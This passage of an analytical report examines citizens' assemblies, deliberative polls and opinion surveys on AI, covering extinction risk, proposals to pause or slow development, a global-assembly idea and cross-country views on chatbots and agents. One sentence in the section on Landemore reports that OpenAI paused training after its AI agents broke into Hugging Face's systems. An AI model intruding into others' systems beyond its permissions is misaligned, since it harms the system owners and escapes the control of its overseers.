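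The study is relevant to assemblies because they consist largely of newcomers. But the speaker co-authored it, it had no control group, and only 89 of about 180 people answered both questionnaires. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate was already 50.5% before the talk. The average rose to 56.9% afterwards. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because respondents chose between bands up to 20 points wide. The influence of speakers also doesn't explain the Belgian result well, because experts there answered points that members had raised, and members who wanted to discuss extinction could have brought it up.

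Members may also prefer problems that somebody knows how to fix. The Swiss procedure built in this preference by asking for operational objectives. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* quotes a participant in the peace group's discussions who complained that even the most knowledgeable people say "Let's stop it!" without offering a feasible way to do so. Another wanted preventive measures at once, before AI reaches superintelligence. The group included the subject in its recommendations despite the difficulty. The Belgian members also wrote about hard problems, including basic income, nuclear fusion and worldwide agreements on AI.

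*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear for the sake of its goals. Members could decide what chance of a catastrophe would be too high without having to propose a remedy, and leave the engineering to others.

The last explanation, that members don't believe in the risk, seems too strong as a description of the general public. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. But poll respondents can agree without giving anything up or thinking extinction likely. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment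 at 5%. Someone who shares that estimate might agree with the statement and still use four days of deliberation to write about retraining.

People may also believe in a risk but turn away from it. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) calls this "existential fatigue" and suggests that it paralyses public deliberation. The idea is plausible, but the paper argues for it without data. In an assembly, people with this fatigue would look the same as people who don't believe in the risk.

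### Two readings of the silence

The silence on extinction may reflect a considered judgement. The Belgian members were aware of the possibility of catastrophe. They opened their text with a fellow member's poem comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, and they cited nuclear weapons treaties as a model for global agreements. After three weekends they still wanted Europe to develop AI faster, and they were less worried than at the start. Both they and the Swiss could have written about extinction but chose other topics. On this reading, people who learn about AI conclude that fakes, jobs and power need attention first, and politicians who want to know what an informed public thinks should take that seriously. Focusing on these issues is also a sensible use of limited time, since a Belgian panel can influence a training budget more easily than it can influence a laboratory in California.

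The silence may instead have come from how organisers set up the exercises. No mini-public in this group voted to reject the subject, and no text explains why it was left out. In Switzerland, 40% of respondents had put uncontrolled or dangerous AI among their top two priorities before the assembly met. The members then heard speakers on other subjects, followed a procedure that favoured practical proposals and had to limit themselves to five issues. The concern ended up as a line in the preamble, probably for reasons other than its merits.

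The second reading fits the Swiss evidence on loss of control better than the first, subject to the reservation about hackers. Neither reading has much support on extinction in the strict sense, because nobody asked the Swiss or Belgian members about it before or after they deliberated.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
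|---|---|
| Remit | Members discuss extinction when the organisers name it, whoever the speakers are |
| Speakers | Members raise it after hearing somebody argue for the risk, and rarely otherwise |
| No known remedy | Members call it serious in private but leave it out, until somebody offers a workable measure |
| Disbelief | Members give it a very low probability in private, both before and after |

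Records of past discussions would be the easiest evidence to gather. If a member brought up extinction and the facilitator moved on, the likely cause is the assembly's remit. Laughter from the other members would suggest disbelief, and questions about what Belgium could possibly do would suggest that they saw no remedy. The Belgian organisers recorded some sessions to test whether AI could summarise them, but did not keep the recordings. The facilitators' notes may still exist.

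A better approach would be an experiment in which organisers run eight assemblies with the same remit and choose four at random to hear an additional debate on extinction, with one speaker for each side. Suppose four of the eight texts then mentioned extinction. If the debate had no effect, the chance that these came from the four assemblies that heard it would be one in 70, because there are 70 ways to pick four assemblies out of eight. Eight full assemblies would cost a great deal, but a deliberative poll already divides its participants into many small groups, and giving half of them a different briefing would add little to the cost.

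Organisers also need to ask members privately about extinction, loss of control and misuse, with a separate question for each. The Belgian organisers could have done this in their before-and-after questionnaire. Its eight statements about AI included one on employment and none on bias, loss of control or extinction.

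## Pauses and the pace of development

People who worry about uncontrolled AI can draw opposite conclusions about how fast the technology should develop. One may want companies to stop for a while. Another may want her own country to build AI faster, so that foreign firms don't control it. "Concern about the pace of AI" can mean four different positions:

| Position | What supporters want | A company about to train a more capable model |
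|---|---|---|
| Pause | A deliberate, temporary stop for some class of AI systems | Waits until somebody lifts the pause |
| Slower development | Smaller or less frequent steps | Trains a smaller model, or trains this one later |
| Faster regulation | Quicker laws and political decisions | Carries on, but rules reach it sooner |
| Faster development at home | More money and staff for domestic AI | Carries on, perhaps with public money |

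Many people combine these. Faster regulation is compatible with the other three, while a pause conflicts with faster development of the same systems.

Faster regulation and slower development can both reduce the number of AI model generations released before a law takes effect. If a law takes three years to pass and apply, and a new generation appears every six months, about six generations come out first. That number falls to three if legislators work twice as fast or companies release models half as often. The EU's AI Act shows how long the process can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT while legislators were still negotiating, and many of the Act's duties began only in August 2026.

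### The Belgian panel

The Belgian members complained that citizens know little about AI compared with "the speed and scale of its rollout", but they did not want the rollout to slow down. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, they wanted governments, libraries and the media to make a large-scale effort to inform people. They also urged decision makers to "take action now", by which they meant that the 27 member states should act together, find promising niches for European AI and agree on how to use it.

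They even counted speed as an advantage of monopolies, because a few rich companies can decide quickly and pay for research. But they objected that power and knowledge end up with a handful of mostly non-European firms. In their view, this dependence costs Europe money because it buys algorithms from abroad, its governments lose income when AI takes over workers' tasks, and the profits of foreign AI companies leave Europe.

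The panel's members wanted Europe to "invest heavily" in AI for research and innovation, and to encourage young people to become AI researchers, preferably in their own country, according to the organisers' press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024). They cited an estimate that reaching the top in AI would take several hundred billion euros, and asked where the money would come from, but did not answer the question. Even €300 billion would be about €670 for each person in the EU, and more than one and a half times the EU's budget for 2024.

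The members also wanted the EU to take the initiative on global agreements, although they recognised that worldwide controls might slow Europe down and help other powers. That worry is reasonable if other countries refuse to sign or cheat. It also applies if everyone obeys a treaty that stops all AI development, because Europe is behind and would stay behind. But an agreement that stopped only the most capable systems would have the opposite effect, because American and Chinese companies would have to wait while European ones caught up. The panel did not consider this kind of pause, which would have served its wish for a stronger Europe.

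The closest the text comes to a reason for not stopping AI is a line in the member's poem at the start: "The genie is out of the bottle, a world without AI is gone". That is an argument against abolishing AI, but it has little bearing on whether companies could wait two years before building the next generation.

### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss members came closer to criticising the pace itself. Their preamble describes AI as developing "very rapidly, perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They went on to call on political authorities, institutions, civil society and the public to act without delay, so they wanted faster politics rather than slower AI. They also thought it crucial to seize the opportunities that AI offers.

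The preamble carries less weight than the formal proposals, and its sense of urgency may predate most of the deliberation. The EPFL AI Center's timetable shows that groups drafted messages for the preamble on the first day, after a lecture on AI and a discussion with two politicians.

None of the proposals would make a company develop AI more slowly. One of the assembly's objectives was to promote AI in accordance with human rights and Swiss values, and two proposals would strengthen research, one of them through lasting public funding. The members' examples of who should get the money include EPFL, which hosted the assembly. They may have named it only because they were meeting there, but a request for public money for the host is still weaker evidence of what the Swiss want than the same request from an assembly held elsewhere.

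The preceding survey gives little sign that people wanted Switzerland to win an AI race. Only 28% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely enthusiastic about AI improving the country's economic competitiveness, the lowest share for any of the six benefits listed. Economic considerations made up 6.2% of the answers on policy priorities, so roughly 12% of people chose them.

### The other exercises

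Nobody else asked for a pause either, though most participants had little opportunity to do so.

| Exercise | What participants wanted | Bearing on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel | Action now, heavy investment, global agreements | Faster regulation and faster development at home |
| Swiss assembly | Action without delay, lasting research funding | Faster regulation, with some support for development at home |
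| Irish health jury | A regulator, and more funding for AI in healthcare | Faster use of AI, under new rules |
| Australian health jury | Approval of medical AI before use | Delays individual products |
| Maryland informed surveys | A government test before release | Delays individual products |
| Stanford's polls and forums | Rules for companies, chatbots, agents and wearables | No question about the pace of AI |

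Requiring a model to pass a test before sale delays its release but does not necessarily slow development. A company can train its next model while it waits for permission to sell the current one, and can use both internally. Approval before sale is therefore a poor substitute for a pause for people who mainly fear an accident inside the laboratory.

The Belgian idea of a penalty for useless applications would slow some projects, but it would not slow the most capable systems if their makers could show that the systems were useful.

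### How attitudes changed

The Belgian and Swiss members both left with a better opinion of AI than they had on arrival. In Belgium, trust in AI rose and worry about its development fell.

In Switzerland, 39 of the 40 members completed an exit survey and on average reported a more favourable perception of AI. The EPFL AI Center calls the shift statistically significant, but its final report does not give the size. It could be small. If s is the standard deviation of the individual changes, the average change among 39 people is significant if it exceeds about

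2.02 × s / √39 = 0.32 s.

If the members answered on an 11-point scale and their changes had a standard deviation of two points, an average rise of 0.65 points would have been enough. In a survey of the region beforehand, 37% of respondents were positive about AI's effect on society, 30% were neutral and 31% were negative, so opinion had room to move in either direction.

The Norwegian control group suggests that discussion in itself does not cause this kind of change. What people hear about AI seems to matter more. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed became more worried after hearing the case for catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose, because that audience answered a different question, but it fits the simple explanation that people move towards the case they have just heard. Organisers can also demonstrate the benefits of AI more easily than some of the risks. The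 Belgian members could try out AI applications, for example, but organisers cannot demonstrate a loss of control.

A member could find AI more useful than she had expected and still want to delay the most powerful systems, so these shifts are not evidence against a pause.

### Did the Belgian panel endorse existing policy?

Petit and Oleart have a harsher explanation for the Belgian panel's support for investment. They call the panel an example of "citizenwashing", in which an institution creates the illusion of acting for a representative group of citizens while leaving no real chance that their views will change anything. Their argument runs as follows:

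1. Large technology companies have lobbied heavily on EU digital policy and shaped it.
2. The organisers presented AI to the panel from within that policy.
3. The sessions reproduced this framing and left little room to contest it.
4. The members' conclusions therefore matched the policy, especially on investment and partnerships between the state and companies.
5. The institutions could then present the policy as something that citizens wanted.

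Petit and Oleart sat in on the Belgian panel and a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds. They examined how the organisers framed the subject, how the sessions worked and what they produced. Their evidence includes similarities between the two panels. The consultancy Missions Publiques organised both, and both began with something like a trade show, where members tried the technology. The Belgian organisers also tested AI transcription on some of the working groups, without success. On framing, Petit and Oleart point to the question wording and mostly positive experts described earlier. They also object that such panels isolate members from trade unions, parties and campaign groups, the organisations that usually challenge a policy in public.

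Observation is a good way to notice who speaks, what gets a laugh and which objections a working group drops, but it cannot show what the members would have written under a different framing, because nobody ran that panel. Comparing the two cases does not help because they are too similar. Both came from EU institutions or a presidency, and the same firm organised them. Agreement with a policy is also not by itself a sign of manipulation. Sixty Belgians who learn that Europe buys most of its AI from abroad might well want Europe to invest, whoever tells them.

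In their defence, the organisers can point to the members' freedom to choose sub-themes and to the text itself, which calls monopolies a danger to democracy, suggests a tax on AI profits and calls for stricter rules on deepfakes than the AI Act contains. A large technology company would not want any of these. The press release also admits "some distance between the concerns of citizens and the content of the AI Act", which organisers seeking only praise would probably have left out.

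Part of the gap, though, comes from the press release's mistaken claim that the Act does not mention AI's environmental impact. The Act lists environmental protection among its aims and requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use. The members would have been right to call these duties weak.

Petit and Oleart's criticism therefore applies to some chapters much more than others. The members of the Belgian panel criticised existing policy on deepfakes, monopolies and the environment, and went beyond it. They agreed with existing policy on whether Europe should build AI faster, the subject on which the organisers' questions left the least room for disagreement. The criticism most weakens this part of the text, which people might cite as proof that informed citizens reject a slowdown.

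### What ordinary polls show about a pause

No mini-public seems to have asked its members directly about a pause, a slowdown or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. This remained true in 2026, when all three became common topics of political debate. The closest case is the Project Save the World group, which thought a pause was ideal but unrealistic.

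Pollsters have asked often. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently. The same is true of questions about a pause:

| Pollster | Respondents | What they considered | For | Against |
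|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Americans | Pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% | — |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator exists and to ban superintelligence permanently | 68% | 25% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in the US | Pausing because AI is good enough now, or continuing for significant benefits | 48% | 31% |

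Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's figure. The other figures come from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

The 20-point gap between 68% and 48% partly reflects how many people chose neither side. Among those who did choose, 73% supported the bill and 61% preferred a pause to continuing, a 12-point gap. Public First's respondents had to weigh a pause against "significant benefits", while Data for Progress described a bill that included a new regulator. The bill also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a voter who wants only one has to accept or reject both. The Wall Street Journal's question included data centres, which some people oppose because of the effect on their electricity bills.

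Public First asked people in six countries whether AI development should pause or continue. A pause was more popular in all six, with support ranging from 45.1% to 50.8%, compared with 30.6% to 39.8% for continuing, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, but nearly half thought that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even at some risk. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the countries would instead accept falling behind for the sake of a safer approach.

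*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling from 2023 in which about 60% already backed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called for.

Respondents to these polls did not have to decide whether a pause would cover chatbots or only the largest new models, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would have to happen before they could start again. An assembly would have to settle these details, and support could fall once members saw how hard the decisions are, or rise if they heard a workable plan. Attitudes to AI improved during the Belgian, Swiss and Norwegian exercises, which suggests support would fall, but none of those organisers offered a speaker who argued for a pause.

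### A precedent from Cambridge

A group of residents once judged whether scientists should go ahead with a feared technology. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared a plague. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a nun, a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards similar to those scientists had proposed at a conference the year before.

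The board was not a mini-public, because the city appointed its members. But the city had imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments while the board worked, so the residents deliberated during a pause with a definite purpose and end. One observer credits the resulting rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, though having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby probably mattered more.

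Cambridge could enforce its decision because the laboratory was inside the city. Scientists who disliked the rules could have moved, but few would have left Harvard to avoid them. A Belgian or Swiss assembly has no such power over the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### Landemore's case for an assembly that sets the pace

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global assembly, following a year in which companies had begun to restrain themselves. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September. Each time, the company decided what to stop and when to resume.

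On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly. He proposed independent evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, shared safety standards among laboratories in democracies, and coordination with China where possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) notes that this agreement has limits, since Altman has stressed that pacing does not mean stopping, and Amodei thinks laboratories in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering.

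In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, explain why agreement among chief executives doesn't end the race (Landemore 2026). American companies say that if they slow down, China will win, and each government fears that its own restraint would give the other an advantage. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

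She and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects the others to leave. In this comparison, the stag stands for a shared slowdown and the hare for racing ahead.

The reasoning can be written out. Say that a country gets S if both countries slow down, H if it races while its rival slows, R if both race, and L if it slows while its rival races. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, it does better by slowing too if

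p × S + (1 − p) × L > p × H + (1 − p) × R.

A country's payoffs might be 10 if both countries slow down (S), 7 if it races while its rival slows down (H), 4 if both race (R) and 0 if it slows down while its rival races (L). It should then slow down once it is more than 57% confident that its rival will too, so better assurance could end the race without a world government. But if H is 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance doesn't help because racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Landemore and Tang's argument holds only if S is larger than H.

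Whether slowing together is better than racing alone depends on how dangerous racing seems. Suppose a lone racer ends in ruin, worth nothing, with probability q, and otherwise wins a prize W. If a shared slowdown is worth S, it is better only if W/S is less than 1/(1 − q). The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's earlier estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of ending humanity within 30 years. If the lone racer faced that risk, slowing together would be better only if W exceeded S by less than 11% at the low estimate or 25% at the high one. Someone who counts human extinction as far worse than gaining nothing would slow down at much lower odds of ruin. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, implies a very large W.

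*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports Landemore on this point. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence because the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is growing, but concedes that greater concern does not necessarily change policy.

If the AI race is a stag hunt, in which each player gains most by cooperating but only if the others do too, companies need a way to check on one another and an observer they all trust. Landemore and Tang think the new evaluators will help with checking. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival has little reason to trust them. The Business Times reports that nine of 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. Under this proposal, the observer would be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent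 of both companies and governments.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already made the case for sortition in AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore recalls on the Democracy Without Borders website that she and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's board with a global assembly. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that a global assembly then being set up, initially focused on climate, could do something similar for AI.

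Landemore sketched how such deliberation might work a month before the September essay. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes three tiers:

- Chatbots ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months.
- People then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators.
- Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, change or replace the text.

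She admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have their own biases. Her August plan also relies on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta to run the opening consultation, but in her September essay she wants an assembly independent of them.

### Why a global assembly may not reassure anyone

The weak point is that assembly members can't check for secret training themselves. An American official who suspects a secret Chinese training run wants to know how many chips are running in a particular data centre. The members would have to rely on inspectors for that, and an official who distrusts the inspectors has no reason to trust a thousand laypeople who repeat their findings.

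Independence is also hard to achieve. In a global assembly of 1,000 members with seats allocated by population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. No American president is likely to let that assembly decide how fast American companies may develop AI. The Chinese members could hardly take part without their government's permission, so Washington would doubt their independence. Both governments have already rejected much milder proposals.

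The assembly also could not force anyone to comply. Landemore compares her global text's authority to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained weight over decades. She suggests that states that refuse to take part would lose access to joint research and favourable supplies of chips. That might persuade a small country, but it is less likely to persuade the United States, which controls much of the chip supply. Decades may also be too slow for AI, whose developers release new models several times a year, and Landemore herself doubts that there is time for a slow process.

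Critics of mini-publics would object even if governments followed their recommendations. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that such bodies expect everyone else to defer blindly to a few randomly chosen people. Referendums would partly address this objection but cause more delay.

The proposal is more convincing if the assembly instead sets the acceptable level of risk and appoints the evaluators. Evaluators can measure what a model does, but how much danger is acceptable is not a technical question. At present, the companies decide this and choose the evaluators. Giving both decisions to an assembly would remove the conflict of interest that worries Landemore and Tang. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, published in August, before the essay on pace, proposes a similar division. Assemblies would set limits in advance, including limits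 on what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether institutions kept to them. Specialists would diagnose incidents, because that work is urgent and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

A national body could also have more power than a global one. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would study AI for three months and then choose three model constitutions, documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. The council would not decide the pace of development, but the US government could make contracts conditional on a limit to development in the same way. Such a limit would bind only companies that want to sell to the federal government, and it would not solve the problem of China.

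Work on public deliberation about AI is still at an early stage. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

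## Where countries agreed and differed

The exercises held so far make it hard to judge how far people in different countries agree, and so whether a single global assembly could speak for them all. The Belgian panel wanted Europe to invest heavily in AI companies, while the Swiss assembly wanted a federal office that respects Swiss neutrality. Belgians and Swiss may want different things, but their organisers also asked them different questions, a year and a half apart, brought in different experts and used different rules for writing the text. Any of these could have produced the difference, and comparing the two texts can't show which.

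Countries are easier to compare when a poll uses the same questions, dates and format in all of them. Any gap between countries must then come from the people, the translation, the way each discussion went, or chance. Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran two such polls on generative AI, in October 2023 and October 2024, each in a different set of countries.

### Four countries on chatbots

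The 2023 forum consisted of four separate deliberations, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in all. National samples ranged from 336 to 414 people, so when support is near 50%, two countries have to differ by more than about 7 points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table gives the percentage of participants in favour before and after the weekend, from Chang and colleagues' published results. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest countries after the weekend, calculated from unrounded figures where possible.

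| Chatbots should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 | 19 |
| Use globally recognised sources, such as the World Health Organization | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 | 19 |
| Use the user's national organisations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 | 18 |
| Draw perspectives from the country where their makers created them | 72 → 77 | 41 → 51 | 39 → 48 | 45 → 58 | 30 |
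| Use data such as the user's online activity to personalise answers | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 | 33 |
| Do the same with the user's permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 | 25 |
| Be humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 | 14 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 | 9 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 | 12 |

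The largest gap between countries in the forum was over letting chatbots use people's online activity, which 65% of Brazilians and 32% of Germans would allow. Data protection law is an unlikely explanation, because Spaniards live under the same EU rules as Germans and were 26 points more willing. German history may matter more, since a dispute over a national census in the 1980s led the country's constitutional court to recognise a right to decide what happens to one's own data.

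After the discussion, majorities in all four countries accepted science, global bodies and national organisations as sources of information, but the countries ranked them differently. Germans put science and global bodies far ahead of national organisations. Brazilians trusted their national organisations about as much as science. Americans were the least keen on global sources, perhaps because their politicians had argued about the World Health Organization during the pandemic.

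The proposal about the country where a chatbot was made is harder to interpret. Most well-known chatbots come from American companies, so a Brazilian who supports it is technically asking for American perspectives. Some of the 77% may have meant that. Others may have pictured a Brazilian chatbot, or thought it honest for a product to reflect where it comes from.

The four countries started within 10 points of one another on whether chatbots should seem human and ended 14 points apart, because opinion shifted in Spain and hardly changed in the others. Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds, but 16 points is the net change, so more may have switched, some in each direction. Spaniards also moved furthest on the statement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots, from 44% to 54%.

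The Spanish result could reflect national attitudes or the particular weekend's event. Participants in each country questioned experts in a shared session, so one persuasive answer in Spanish could have swayed hundreds of people at once. With only one deliberation per country, researchers cannot separate these explanations. The organisers could have tested this by splitting the Spanish sample between two sets of experts.

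### Agreement about consent

Participants in all four countries largely agreed that chatbots should tell users they are bots, with only 3 to 5% thinking they never need to. Opinions differed on how often they should do so. After the discussion, 27% of Brazilians wanted a reminder with every answer, compared with 6% of Spaniards. Views on romantic relationships with chatbots were nearly identical across the countries, with 36.6% to 37.7% in each willing to allow them if users are informed. More than 72% in each country wanted companies to train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship.

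Levels of support are not fully comparable across countries because people in some countries agree more readily with whatever a questionnaire proposes. Survey researchers call this acquiescence and tend to find more of it in Latin America than in northern Europe. Two of the forum's proposals allow a rough test. One was that chatbots should use data such as online activity, and the other was that they should prioritise standardised answers that do not rely on it. If shares a and b of a group support the two proposals, at least a + b − 100% must support both. This minimum is 26% in Brazil (65 + 61 − 100), 16% in Spain, 8% in the United States and zero in Germany. Some of these people may have seen no contradiction, but the pattern suggests that part of Brazil's lead on many proposals comes from a greater tendency to agree.

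Comparing two answers from the same country avoids most of this, because the habit inflates both. Several proposals came in two versions, one with an added condition. The next table shows how many points of support the condition added after deliberation.

| Condition | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives permission to use online activity | +18 | +26 | +21 | +27 |
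| The user is informed that the chatbot is humanlike | +40 | +43 | +43 | +33 |
| Perspectives from national organisations must respect human rights and not marginalise groups | +18 | +40 | +34 | +24 |

Informing users and asking their permission first mattered a great deal in every country. The countries differed much more over human rights, which made more than twice as much difference to Germans as to Brazilians. This gap is perhaps the one in the forum most likely to reflect a national difference in values, since neither the wording nor a tendency to agree easily explains it.

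Age explains little of the difference between Brazil and Germany. About 47% of the Brazilian participants were under 35, compared with 20% of the Germans. Even if younger people in both countries were 30 points more relaxed about their data than older people, this would produce a gap of only about 8 points (0.27 × 30), a quarter of the gap over online activity.

### Five countries on AI agents

The 2024 forum took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) also reports a control group of 1,033. The subject had changed from chatbots to AI agents.

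CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes views on 19 proposals. Participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, rather than have it remember by default or ask only once. They wanted agents to report what they had done, ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and tell users when they were picking up on emotional cues. They also wanted people to learn about AI before using it. Participants found AI help with a real-life relationship more acceptable if the other person knew about it, as majorities in all four countries had in 2023.

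The five countries still differed in how cautious they were. After the discussion, 82.8% of Nigerians approved of agents remembering past behaviour and preferences by default, the highest share of the five, compared with 58.1% of South Africans, the lowest. This gap of almost 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With fewer than 180 participants per country on average, a gap near 50% support has to exceed about 10 points to stand out from chance. Nigerians were also enthusiastic about delegating work, and 92% agreed that agents that complete tasks on their own would save users time.

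Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants in 2024 favoured agents that are humanlike and respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents tailored to their culture or region to standardised ones. In 2023, Spain was the only one of four countries with a majority for humanlike chatbots. These results do not establish that Indians and Nigerians want more humanlike machines than Germans do, because the 2024 finding combines being humanlike with responding to emotions. Germans strongly supported the second on its own in 2023, when 76% approved of chatbots that use emotional cues to offer support if the user is informed, more than in any of the other three countries.

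Opinion moved in opposite directions on one statement, that people will feel less lonely with AI. Agreement rose in all four countries in 2023, though by only 0.1 points in Brazil, while CDDRL lists nearly the same statement among those that lost approval in 2024. Possible reasons are the different countries, the extra year of experience with the technology, the change from chatbots to agents, and the new briefing materials. No country took part in both forums, so the results cannot be compared within a single country.

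Dropout weakened the samples. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 271 of the 570 people in the discussion and control groups completed the second questionnaire. Those who dropped out may well have been those least interested in AI.

### How far opinion moves over time

Participants in all of Meta's forums on AI were asked how AI affects them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) combined their answers about everyday life, work and personal life into the share of people who think AI has a positive impact on them.

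| Forum | Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023, chatbots | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023, chatbots | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023, chatbots | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024, agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024, agents | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024, agents | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
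| 2024, agents | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024, agents | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025, AI glasses | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Opinion of AI improved after deliberation in every country, though hardly at all in South Africa. The order of the countries is plausible, since rich countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI than middle-income ones, as they are in this table.

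However, comparing one country in 2023 with another in 2025 can mistake a change over time for a difference between countries. Among Americans who had not yet deliberated, the share who saw a positive impact fell by 11.6 points in two years, which is about as large as the gap between Brazil and Spain in 2023. (Stanford's text says the share after deliberation fell by 9.7 points, but the figures in its own table, 54.4% and 47.2%, differ by 7.2.) India took part in 2024 and again in 2025 alongside the United States, so the matching Indian figure for 2025 would show whether optimism had also fallen there.

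### What Meta left off the agenda

Meta chose both the subjects and the countries. The four countries it chose for 2023 all had many Meta users. For 2024, it wanted to hear from people outside the rich world, and to move from general principles to specific trade-offs over personalisation and humanlike AI. Meta describes the 2024 forum as feedback from its users, while CDDRL describes representative samples of each country's population. A Nigerian who has never used WhatsApp or Facebook would belong only to the second group.

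The proposals concern how a product should behave, and most begin with "AI chatbots should" or "Users should be able to" without specifying who would enforce them. When 83% of Brazilians say that chatbots should ask permission before using online activity, they may want a law, a company policy or a button in the settings. A German who gives the same answer may think the matter is already settled, because EU law requires a legal basis for using personal data. The forums are therefore good evidence that people in very different countries want chatbots to ask permission, but weak evidence about whether they want their governments to require it.

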